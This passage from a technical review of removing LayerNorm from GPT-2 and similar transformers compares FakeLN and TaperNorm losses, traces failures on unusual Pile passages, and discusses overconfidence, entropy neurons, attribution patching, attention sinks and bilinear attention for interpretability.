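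Both groups also tried a plain linear function, and training failed. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh from an image classifier but kept α, accuracy reached 61.0 percent before training diverged, compared with 82.5 percent with the tanh. Chen and colleagues found that training succeeded if they clipped the linear function at −1 and 1. Accuracy was then 82.2 percent, compared with 82.3 percent with LayerNorm. Unbounded functions could also work if they grew slowly enough.

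These failures are consistent with the success of FakeLN, which is linear but is introduced only after the model has trained with normalization. TaperNorm also starts with ordinary normalization, even when used in pretraining. The results suggest that a transformer needs something to control extreme values early in training and can learn to do without it later, though the failures occurred in image classifiers and the successful removals in language models.

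Somani's results also favour removing normalization after training. Somani first trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch with BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm. The model whose only change was BandNorm had a loss 0.18 nats higher than the ordinary baseline. The model trained with LayerNorm, which was then removed, was only 0.07 nats above that baseline, and most of that gap came from its simpler attention and MLP functions.

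## What a model loses without normalization

On ordinary web text, GPT-2 predicts almost as well without LayerNorm as with it. Baroni and colleagues' FakeLN models have losses 0.014 to 0.067 nats above those of their vanilla fine-tuned controls. These averages don't show that the largest model fails completely on a few unusual passages, or that the LN-free models tend to put too much probability on their top predictions. The final normalizer matters for both problems because it limits how large the logits can grow.

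### Losses and the right baseline

Kanavalau and colleagues evaluated their TaperNorm models with Baroni and colleagues' code, so both sets of results can go in one table. Internal-Taper removes every LayerNorm except the final one, which All-Taper also removes. The last column excludes passages containing tokens that occur in The Pile but not in OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset.

| Size | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
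|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| | Control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| | FakeLN | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| | Internal-Taper | 3.058 | 2.838 | 2.837 |
| | All-Taper | 3.069 | 2.833 | 2.842 |
| Medium | Original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| | Control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| | FakeLN | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| | Internal-Taper | 2.755 | 2.594 | 2.594 |
| | All-Taper | 2.772 | 2.625 | 2.619 |
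| Large | Original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
| | Control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| | FakeLN | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| | Internal-Taper | 2.628 | 2.786 | 2.491 |
| | All-Taper | 2.623 | 2.654 | 2.481 |
| XL | Original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| | Control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| | FakeLN | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |
| | Internal-Taper | 2.514 | 2.530 | 2.384 |
| | All-Taper | 2.531 | 2.650 | 2.400 |

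On OpenWebText, every FakeLN model has a lower loss than the original GPT-2 of the same size, by 0.052 nats for XL. This is because the extra training fits the model more closely to OpenWebText than training on OpenAI's own dataset did. The XL control, which kept LayerNorm and trained for the same 800 steps, improved by 0.077 nats. Removing LayerNorm therefore raised XL's loss by 0.025 nats, or its perplexity by about 2.6 percent.

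On the filtered Pile, comparing the LN-free model with the original instead overstates the harm from removing LayerNorm, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText makes GPT-2 slightly worse on other text even when LayerNorm stays. For GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning with LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.073 nats, and removing LayerNorm added only 0.009. In their blog post, Baroni and colleagues list the losses of both the LN-free model and the control fine-tuned with LayerNorm, but the bracketed figure is the LN-free model's gap from the original, which is 0.081 for Large.

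The table doesn't show which removal method is better. On OpenWebText, both TaperNorm versions have a lower loss than FakeLN in Small and Large, but a higher loss in XL. In GPT-2 Large, All-Taper also has a lower loss than the control, by 0.001 nats on OpenWebText and 0.026 on the filtered Pile. Removing normalization probably didn't improve the model. Kanavalau and colleagues took the controls from Baroni and colleagues instead of training their own, so small differences between the training setups could produce gaps of this size. Keeping the final LayerNorm seems to help a little, since Internal-Taper's loss on OpenWebText is 0.010 to 0.017 nats lower than All-Taper's in every size except Large.

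Baroni and colleagues found that the gap to the control stayed roughly constant with longer fine-tuning, though they had expected it to close. Heimersheim's earlier runs on GPT-2 Small fit this pattern. After 1,000 steps, one LN-free model had a loss on OpenWebText 0.025 nats higher than its control. Another, trained for 2,450 steps, was 0.032 nats higher than a control trained for 2,000. In contrast, the gap for the bilinear version of TinyLlama was still shrinking when training stopped.

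Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit, though in the blog post they also mention the removal procedure as a possible cause of the difference. A commenter on Heimersheim's post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* suggested training the model without LayerNorm to match the original's full probability distribution at each position. Both groups trained only on the actual next token, which gives the model much less information about what it should reproduce.

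Benchmark scores add little evidence so far. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, Heimersheim's best LN-free model scored 29.5 percent, against 29.6 for the original and 30.0 for the control. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent, so GPT-2 Small's score has little room to fall. The April 2026 slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describe the LN-free models' performance on standard benchmarks as closely matching the original.

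One question in the same slides is whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", which implies that it also worked on Pythia, another family of open language models. As of the 2025 blog post, Baroni and colleagues had started on Pythia but run out of time.

### Three passages that break GPT-2 XL

The FakeLN version of GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130 nats on the full Pile, far above the 10.8 nats it would get by guessing uniformly. But its median loss per token is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The range that covers 99.9 percent of its losses ends at 49, compared with 43 for the original. Three of the 10,000 test passages cause nearly all of the excess. The test set has 10.2 million tokens, so those three passages must average more than 400,000 nats per token.

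One is a US court opinion, in which a form feed (the character that starts a new page) follows a line break. The other two are Go and C++ code with tabs at the start of lines. Neither tabs nor form feeds occur in OpenWebText. In the Go code, the first tab has a loss of 51 nats, and the model then recovers. Some lines later, an ordinary pair of brackets has a loss of about 600,000, and the tokens after it have losses from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

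Baroni and colleagues attribute the model's errors to token combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data. That explains why the errors occur, but they are probably so large because the normalizers are gone. LayerNorm scales every vector to the same length before applying the gain. For GPT-2 XL, which has a width of 1,600, that length is √1600 = 40. This scaling means the weights limit how large the logits can get, whatever the input. With FakeLN, an oversized vector passes through all 48 blocks without being rescaled and can produce logits of any size.

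Internal-Taper keeps the limit because it keeps the final LayerNorm, and its XL model has a loss of 2.53 on the full Pile. All-Taper has no such limit and still reached 2.65, so removing every normalizer doesn't always lead to this failure. But All-Taper is 0.183 nats behind the control on the full Pile and 0.018 behind on the filtered version. Similarly, the FakeLN version of GPT-2 Large is 0.127 nats behind the control on the full Pile and 0.009 behind on the filtered one. These models handle unfamiliar tokens poorly even when no passage breaks them. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to outliers and to shifts in the data as an open question.

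The filtered figures are therefore weak evidence of how the models perform on some common kinds of text. The filter drops every passage that contains certain tokens, the most frequent of which are the tab, the double line break, the non-breaking space and the carriage return. The tab alone appears 4.3 million times in a million samples of The Pile, and the filter probably removes much of the computer code. Anyone who wants to study how an LN-free GPT-2 XL handles code should check its losses on code first. Fine-tuning on text that includes these characters might prevent the problem, but the published models were fine-tuned only on OpenWebText.

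### Overconfidence

Entropy measures how spread out a model's predictions are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Baroni and colleagues found that average entropy fell from 2.86 nats in the original GPT-2 Medium to 2.53 in the LN-free version.

Lower entropy is a problem only if the extra confidence is unjustified. To check this, Baroni and colleagues computed the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives its top predictions a probability of 60 percent and 55 percent of them are right, those predictions have an error of 0.05. The LN-free GPT-2 Medium has an error of 0.034. The paper gives 0.0019 for the original, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, because the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. With that correction, the error rose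 by a factor of about 1.8.

Both comparisons use the original model as the baseline instead of the fine-tuned control. For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues also report the control, on 1,000 passages from the filtered Pile. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its average loss would equal its average entropy, so the difference between the two is another measure of overconfidence:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
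|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| FakeLN | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

By this measure, fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the added overconfidence, since the control is almost as overconfident as the FakeLN model. The FakeLN model also has higher entropy than the control. The only sign that removal contributes is the calibration error, which rises by just 0.003. In XL, then, removal itself seems to add little to the significant overconfidence that Baroni and colleagues report in all their LN-free models. Its contribution in Medium is harder to judge without the control's figures.

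### Confidence neurons

A few unusual neurons in the last MLP may be part of the explanation. Using a definition from Stolfo and colleagues (2024), Baroni and colleagues looked for neurons that have large output weights but change every logit by nearly the same amount. Adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so on their own these neurons would have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

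Entropy neurons affect the prediction through the final LayerNorm. Each one writes to the residual stream in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits through the unembedding. This makes the vector longer and raises σ, and dividing by a larger σ shrinks the vector's other components. The logits move closer together, which makes the prediction less confident without changing which token ranks first.

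In the earlier RMSNorm example, adding 6 to the second entry of (3, 1) reduced the normalized first entry from 1.34 to 0.56. Suppose that the unembedding ignores the second entry, and that two tokens have logits equal to plus and minus the normalized first entry. Adding 6 then lowers the top token's probability from 94 to 75 percent. FakeLN divides by the same constant in both cases, so adding 6 to the second entry would not change the probability.

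To test this, Baroni and colleagues replaced each such neuron's activation with its average over the dataset (mean ablation). In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three neurons lowered entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The effect was weaker in the control. In the LN-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

Given how the neurons work, this result follows almost mathematically from making the final normalizer linear. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning did not give them a new function. All three versions of the model have the same confidence neurons, with large weights and little effect on the ranking of tokens. The weaker effect in the control is more surprising, and Baroni and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it. In the smaller models, fine-tuning slightly reduced the set of directions that have little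 or no effect on the unembedding's output, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

The loss gap is not explained by the missing behavior of these neurons. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, the control's entropy fell to about 2.785 nats, the same as the LN-free model's. But the LN-free model's loss was still about 0.06 nats higher than the ablated control's, close to the full gap between the LN-free model and the original control on the filtered Pile.

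The neurons also matter less in larger models. Ablating the top three has about a tenth of the effect in GPT-2 XL that it has in GPT-2 Small, and in the opposite direction. According to a figure caption in the blog post by Baroni and colleagues, the neurons lower confidence in Small and raise it in XL. The paper's appendix also reports a reversal but gives the opposite direction for XL, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

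### The final normalizer as a scale anchor

Kanavalau and colleagues give a more general reason why the final normalizer matters. They consider what happens to the loss ℓ on one token when we multiply the final residual vector h by a positive number a.

With a final normalizer, nothing happens. Ignoring the tiny constant under the square root, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same output for ah as for h, so ℓ does not depend on a. Its derivative with respect to a, taken at a = 1, is therefore zero:

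h · ∇ℓ = 0

The gradient has no component along h, so training cannot lower the loss just by making the vector longer.

Without the normalizer, multiplying h by a multiplies every logit by a. Let zᵢ be the logit of token i, pᵢ its probability, and y the correct token. Since ℓ = −z_y + ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), the same derivative is now

h · ∇ℓ = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − z_y

This is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities, minus the correct token's logit. Suppose the correct token ranks first, and its logit is at least m above all the others. The other tokens share a probability of 1 − p_y, and none of their logits is higher than z_y − m, so

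h · ∇ℓ ≤ −(1 − p_y)m < 0

A small step of gradient descent then makes h longer. If the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only other token has 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits reduces the loss to 0.018, although the predicted token stays the same. Kanavalau and colleagues call this tendency logit chasing.

The inequality applies only to tokens that the model already ranks first. If the correct token in the example were the one with logit 0, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 2.13 to 4.02, and training would make h shorter. In a perfectly calibrated model, these opposite effects cancel on average. The proof shows that the length of h directly controls confidence, and that training can increase that length wherever the model is usually right. It doesn't show that a language model's logits must grow without limit, since no model can predict every next token. With a final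 normalizer, training can still enlarge the logits by increasing the gain or the unembedding weights, but those changes affect all tokens together.

The fixed-target penalty can replace the normalizer as a scale anchor. For a vector with root mean square r and a target s, the penalty is λ(r − s)², and its derivative with respect to a is

h · ∇L_aux = 2λ(r − s)r

This is positive when r is above the target, so training makes the vector shorter, and negative when r is below it. With λ = 0.1 and a target of 10, a vector with r = 11 gives 2.2. The logits 2 and 0 in the example give −0.24, which this penalty would easily outweigh.

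Logit chasing could explain some of the overconfidence in the FakeLN models, whose penalty has no fixed target, but the evidence is indirect. Kanavalau and colleagues report losses but not calibration for their GPT-2 models, and the slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of overconfidence as an open question.

### Tapering small models during pretraining

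The clearest evidence for scale anchoring comes from the TinyStories models that Kanavalau and colleagues trained from scratch. When they removed the final normalizer and used no penalty, the logits grew rapidly. The penalty suppressed most of this growth and brought gradient sizes close to those in models that kept the final normalizer.

The next table gives the validation losses with the penalty in place. Each figure is an average over six runs, except where noted below:

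| Parameters | Ordinary model | Internal-Taper | All-Taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

The gaps are small but larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most about 0.004. For All-Taper, the gap fell from 0.039 nats in the smallest model to 0.010 in the largest. This is encouraging for larger models, but all of the models tested have just eight layers, and the largest trained for twice as many steps as the smallest, so size may not be the only cause.

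One of the six All-Taper runs at 9 million parameters ended with an unusually high loss, and Kanavalau and colleagues left it out of the average. They consider Internal-Taper the more stable version.

### Instability during removal

A removal run can also fail. In the larger GPT-2 models, Baroni and colleagues found that either the gradients grow over several steps until the model breaks, or a single step ruins it without warning. They believe both failures happen when the constant that replaces σ is too far from the true value. Longer gaps between removals helped with the gradual failures, and lower learning rates and larger batches helped more generally, but they still often had to restart from a saved checkpoint.

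Estimating σ was difficult partly because training ran on a single GPU, which could process only a small batch at a time when the model was large. If a small batch happened to contain unusual text, its average σ was unrepresentative, and freezing that value could destabilize the model. The moving average over many batches solved this problem.

The first position also caused problems. Heimersheim's code had a bug in how it applied the special constant for that position. Fixing the bug made LayerNorm removal smoother, but when Baroni and colleagues later removed the special constants, the loss almost always jumped and never recovered. Their final method doesn't use special constants.

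A model can adapt to a single constant by no longer making its first vector unusually long. In the LN-free GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position stays about 300 to 500 long throughout the network instead of growing to 3,600. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the auxiliary penalty. Many attention heads normally put much of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The share of heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention there fell only from 55 to 45 percent, so most of these sinks do not depend on an unusually long vector.

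In Heimersheim's two runs with a falling learning rate, the loss began to rise again near the end of training, long after the last LayerNorm had been removed. A lower learning rate normally makes training more stable, and Heimersheim does not know why the opposite happened.

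## Which analyses become exact without normalization

Removing LayerNorm makes it possible to compute exactly how much each component adds directly to a logit. Researchers had also expected removal to improve attribution patching, a fast way of estimating causal effects, but it did not.

### Direct effects on the logits

The final residual vector r is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. A component's direct effect is the difference its output makes to a logit through this sum alone, ignoring how later layers responded to it. To compute it, one subtracts the component's output c from r, then applies the final normalizer and the unembedding again. For a token with unembedding vector u,

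direct effect = Norm(r)·u − Norm(r − c)·u

The usual estimate, direct logit attribution, skips the second normalization and divides c by the scale s already recorded for r:

estimate = (c·u)/s

If RMSNorm has a gain of one, r = (3, 4), c = (3, 0) and u = (0, 1), the estimate is 0, because the component writes nothing to the second entry, the only one that affects this token's logit. The root mean square of r is 3.54, so the logit is 4/3.54 = 1.13. Without the component, the vector is (0, 4), its root mean square is 2.83, and the logit is 1.41. The true direct effect is therefore −0.28, because the component lowers the logit just by making the vector longer. With a fixed divisor, the logit would be the same with and without the component, so the estimate and the direct effect would both be 0.

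If s′ is the scale after removal, the error is

direct effect − estimate = (r − c)·u × (1/s − 1/s′)

The error therefore depends on what all the other components wrote, and it grows with the change in scale.

Direct logit attribution divides a logit exactly even with LayerNorm. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that treating the standard deviation as a constant does not change the result of the computation. In the example, the estimates for (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 0 and 1.13, which add up to the actual logit. The direct effects, −0.28 and 1.13, do not add up to it. An estimate is wrong only as a prediction of what would happen without the component. This distinction is unnecessary in an LN-free model.

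Baroni and colleagues measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. They divided the average error by the average size of the direct effect:

| GPT-2 Small | Error | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Control | 58% | 39–75% |
| LN-free | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the code works. The other rows are more informative because they show how far a popular method can be from the quantity it estimates. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning increased the error. The 49 percent error is a ratio of averages, so it doesn't mean that each head's estimate is off by half. Baroni and colleagues used this ratio because they found no consistent proportion between the error and the effect in individual cases.

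Measuring the error on a single logit may also inflate the figure. Rescaling the final vector changes any offset shared by all the logits, even though a shared offset doesn't affect the probabilities. Measuring the error on the difference between two logits would exclude this offset.

Removing a few very large activations can change the normalizer's divisor much more than removing one head. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in a model with 340 million parameters by setting four large entries to zero at the input of each full-attention layer. On SWDE, a test of extracting facts from documents, the score fell from 30.5 to 2.3 percent when the normalizer recomputed its divisor, but only to 29.7 percent when it kept the old one, so nearly all the damage on this test came from rescaling the remaining activations. On a similar test, FDA, freezing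 the divisor recovered little, and in a larger model it lowered the average score. An ablation in a model with normalization therefore combines the effect of removing a component with the effect of rescaling the rest, and their relative sizes are hard to guess in advance.

Some attribution errors have a simpler cause and can be fixed without a new model. OLMo-3 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. When *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) summed the contributions of OLMo-3-7B's components along one direction without this step, the total was 3.05 times the true value. Including the normalization brought the ratio to 0.9999.

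Computing the true direct effect on a particular prompt is also easy in an ordinary model, since it only requires normalizing one more vector. LN removal helps more with weight-based analysis. With one divisor for all tokens, a neuron's direct effect on the logits is its activation times a fixed vector, which an analyst can compute from the weights. Sharkey's expansion of a one-block transformer with a bilinear layer left out normalization. With a fixed divisor, its terms for pairs of heads would be exact, given the attention patterns.

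### Attribution patching did not improve

Direct effects leave out everything that happens in later layers. To include it, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, one "clean" and one "corrupted", copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure the change in the output. Each activation tested needs its own run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster approximation based on gradients. If a is the activation in the corrupted run and a + δ the one in the clean run, then

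f(a + δ) − f(a) ≈ ∇f(a)·δ

where f is the output of interest, usually a difference between two logits. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every activation at once.

There was good reason to blame normalization for errors in attribution patching's estimate, and *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* lists the method among those that normalization complicates. A normalizer's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so the gradient along the current vector is zero. Suppose the corrupted vector is (4, 0), the clean one is (0, 4), and f is the first entry after RMSNorm. Patching lowers f from 1.41 to 0. But at (4, 0) the gradient of f is zero in both directions, so attribution patching predicts no change. With a fixed divisor of 2.83, it would predict the drop exactly.

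Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to work badly. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions in the control and subtracted the same sum for the LN-free model, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The average difference over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no sign of improvement.

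In their blog post, Baroni and colleagues conclude by elimination that softmax and the MLPs must be the main limiting factors. They did not linearize either one to see whether the error fell. They also tested only one task and the smallest GPT-2 model, and fine-tuning could have made the remaining components more nonlinear. Still, the result is strong evidence that normalization was not the main obstacle here.

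Softmax can cause large errors in a linear approximation, as *AtP* (2024) explains. If only one key changes, the attention to that position is a sigmoid of its score, and the sigmoid is almost flat at either end. Lowering the score from 5 to −1, relative to the other positions, reduces attention from 0.99 to 0.27, a drop of 0.72. The gradient at 5 predicts a drop of 0.04. The proposed fix recomputes the softmax for each changed query or key and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

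*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also locates the error in the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the model's output as that neuron changes. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They describe LayerNorm as approximately linear in normal operation, which would explain why removing it did not help, but they do not measure its share of the curvature.

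They correct the estimate by adding a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. When δ is large, they split the change into several steps. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model, name-completion task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
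|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

These models all keep their normalizers. The five-step version needs 10 backward passes per head and prompt instead of one, but it reduces the error far more than LN removal did. The comparison is loose because Zhang and Wang patched individual heads, while Baroni and colleagues patched the whole residual stream. Still, for causal estimates on particular prompts, improving the approximation seems more promising than modifying the model.

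Researchers can also freeze the normalization scale only when computing gradients. *RelP* (2025) does this and reports more faithful estimates than attribution patching with similar compute. It also changes how gradients pass through gated layers, and the version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) freezes the attention pattern as well, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from freezing the scale.

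Bilinear layers would help with the second-order correction. For an interaction matrix Q,

(x + δ)ᵀQ(x + δ) − xᵀQx = 2xᵀQδ + δᵀQδ

The gradient gives the first term on the right and the correction gives the second, with no remainder. This is exact only for a single layer with a fixed divisor in front of it. A second bilinear layer would introduce products of four inputs.

### Why attention sinks survive

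Without LayerNorm, the first position's vector no longer grows unusually long, but most attention sinks remain. In ordinary GPT-2 models, the vector grows in layer 2 in Small, layer 3 in Medium and layers 7 to 13 in XL, then shrinks near the end of the network. The drop in sinks in GPT-2 Medium, from 55.3 to 45.3 percent of heads, is probably real, because the confidence intervals do not overlap. But Baroni and colleagues give no figure for the control, so fine-tuning alone may explain part of the drop.

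Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* how long vectors and normalization work together. When a few entries are huge, dividing by the vector's scale makes all the others negligible. RMSNorm turns both (3000, 2, 1) and (3000, −1, 4) into roughly (1.73, 0, 0). The first token's vector has such huge entries, so every attention head receives nearly the same input from it, whatever the word, and heads can learn to attend to it by default. FakeLN doesn't shrink the huge entries, so they are much less useful to a model without LayerNorm.

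But models can create sinks in other ways. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing only the normalization:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| RMSNorm before and after | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Of the three models, the Dynamic Tanh model had the smallest activations and the most attention sinks. It still used the first token as a reference point, without needing a long vector. None of these models is LN-free, but the pattern matches the one in GPT-2.

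The same paper also uses the interaction matrix to study the huge activations in Llama 2 7B, which come mainly from an early SwiGLU layer. For the tokens involved, Swish leaves its inputs almost unchanged, so the layer behaves like a bilinear one. Sun and colleagues computed the symmetric matrix for each output entry and found that the entries with huge activations each had one dominant eigenvalue, with nearly the same eigenvector. An input along that direction therefore makes all of those entries large at once. The analysis didn't require modifying the model, but it did require data to show that Swish was nearly linear for these tokens.

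### Using an LN-free model as a stand-in

Baroni and colleagues suggest using an LN-free GPT-2 as a proxy for the original, with caution. On the name-completion task, attribution patching gave very similar results across layers in the original, the control and the LN-free model. This is encouraging, but patching the whole residual stream is too coarse to show whether the same heads perform the same functions in each model.

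The LN-free model is clearly unsuitable for studying why GPT-2 produces such a long first vector, or how it regulates its confidence, since the neurons involved in that regulation no longer have any effect. For other questions, the LN-free model's exact direct effects are exact only for that model. Anyone using it as a stand-in for the original needs to know how well the two models' direct effects match. Baroni and colleagues did not report this, because they compared each model's estimates with its own direct effects. The mismatch could be smaller or larger than the 49 percent error that the stand-in is supposed to avoid.

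Freezing the scale inside the original model avoids this problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 Small to look for backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job. Disabling heads also changes the scale in later layers. Fixing the scales at their values from the intact run helped the method separate known backups from other heads, raising its AUC from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The backups kept 81 percent of their increase in activity, so rescaling had not created the effect.

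This method seems the better choice for explaining GPT-2 itself on a given set of prompts. But the frozen values come from running the model on those prompts, so a purely weight-based analysis still requires an LN-free model.

Toy models give some reason to expect broad findings to carry over. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic without normalization, a common practice in interpretability research, and compared them with versions that used RMSNorm. Ablating components showed the same qualitative patterns in both, but separated the components' roles more cleanly without RMSNorm. However, each model was trained with or without normalization from the start, so these results provide little evidence about what fine-tuning preserves.

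### Later uses

Baroni and colleagues hoped that their models would make it easier to find sparse circuits (small sets of components and connections that explain a behavior). Published work using the released models seems rare so far. The April 2026 slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still include an invitation for other researchers to try the models.

The clearest gain comes from Somani, who applied the removal method to a different GPT-2-sized model. Without a final normalizer, the logits are a linear function of the final residual vector plus a constant, so one can calculate exactly how far every entry of that vector can move before the model's choice between two tokens changes. The limit is the difference between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute differences, entry by entry, between the tokens' unembedding vectors. For example, if the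 logits differ by 2 and the unembedding vectors differ by (3, −1), each entry can move by up to 2/4 = 0.5. In a small model with BandNorm, the same kind of check was inconclusive for half the inputs.

Somani used this to verify a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The circuit has three connections, running from the embedding through the first MLP and one attention head to the logits. A computer check proved that the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that changing the entries of the final vector by up to 0.01 never alters the answer.

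Even in the LN-free model, the products of queries and keys made the original attention heads too complex to verify. Somani had to replace the learned attention pattern with a short program that selects positions by simple rules, and then retrain the head's output. Before that, an automatic search had found a quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections, but it failed on one of 512 new prompts. A similar circuit for brackets was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

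## Softmax attention and depth: what stays hard to analyze

In a transformer with bilinear MLPs and no normalization layers, each MLP would have an exact table of pairwise interactions, and every component's output would reach later layers at a fixed scale. But every attention head would still contain a softmax, which is not a polynomial. Even without the softmax, each layer would multiply products formed by earlier layers, so the table for the whole network would quickly become too large to write down as layers were added.

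### What softmax does to the weights

An attention head scores a pair of positions with the dot product of a query and a key. Both are linear in the residual stream, so a score is a sum of products of two inputs, and the head's weights show which pairs of tokens would score highly. Softmax is harder to analyze because it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential has an infinite power series, 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, which introduces products of four inputs, six inputs and so on. The division makes each attention weight depend on every other position the head can attend to. A position with a score of 2 gets 88 percent of the attention if there is one other position with a score of 0, but only 7 percent if there are 100 of them.

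*TensorLens* (2026) expresses an entire ordinary transformer, softmax included, as a single linear operator. But the operator depends on the input, as the matrix for a ReLU layer does, so an analyst has to recompute it for each text.

The exponential and the division in softmax both seem to help prediction. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested each without the other. Without the exponential, attention was too flat to separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, and without the division, raising one token's weight did not lower the others. Both versions had a higher loss than the full softmax. Flipping the sign of every attention weight hardly changed the loss, though, so the weights don't need to be positive.

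Training a model from scratch without other nonlinear components can also make softmax attention too even or too narrow. In *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025), 58 percent of the heads in a model with GELU and no LayerNorm spread their attention almost evenly, compared with 23 percent in a similar model with ReLU. *AERO* (2024) also made the MLPs of a GPT-2 model linear, leaving softmax as the only nonlinearity. Many heads in the early layers spread their attention across all positions, heads in the deeper layers narrowed to almost a single position, and the loss soon became NaN. Normalizing the MLPs' weights or scaling their outputs prevented the collapse. Unlike LayerNorm, these fixes do not depend on the token, so one can fold them into the weights after training.

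Cryptographers have their own reasons for wanting a transformer made of polynomials, and they also found softmax difficult. According to *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), softmax and LayerNorm are harder to approximate than activation functions because they act on whole vectors and combine several non-polynomial operations. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, replaced the exponential with an even power p:

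weight on position j = sⱼᵖ / Σᵢ sᵢᵖ

They fine-tuned Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to use this function, then approximated the division, LayerNorm and GELU with polynomials. The largest model came close to the original on most of eight benchmarks, but on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy with five examples in the prompt fell from 56.8 to 48.7 percent.

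Like the polynomial versions of Llama 3 8B, this model doesn't help much with reading weights, because approximating the division accurately requires a high-degree polynomial.

### Bilinear attention

Bilinear attention has neither the exponential nor the division. Each head computes two scores for every pair of positions, from two separate sets of queries and keys, and uses their product as the attention weight:

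aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

The output at position i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over all positions j up to i, where vⱼ is the value vector. The two queries, the two keys and the value each contribute one factor from the residual stream, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note. Unlike a softmax weight, aᵢⱼ does not depend on the scores at other positions, so a weight of 2 stays 2 whether there is one other position or 100.

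The weights can also be negative. The project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* describes a small model trained on an artificial language with simple rules, such as one that "at" follows "big" if "beach" came a few words earlier. Two of the four rules of this kind appear as positive entries in the table of attention scores. The other two appear as negative entries, so an analyst who looked only for high attention would miss them. The head's output for those words is also negative, so multiplying it by the negative score gives a positive result.

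Bilinear attention is less expressive than softmax. To see why, let d be the head size, the number of entries in each query or key. The product of two dot products is itself a dot product between longer vectors:

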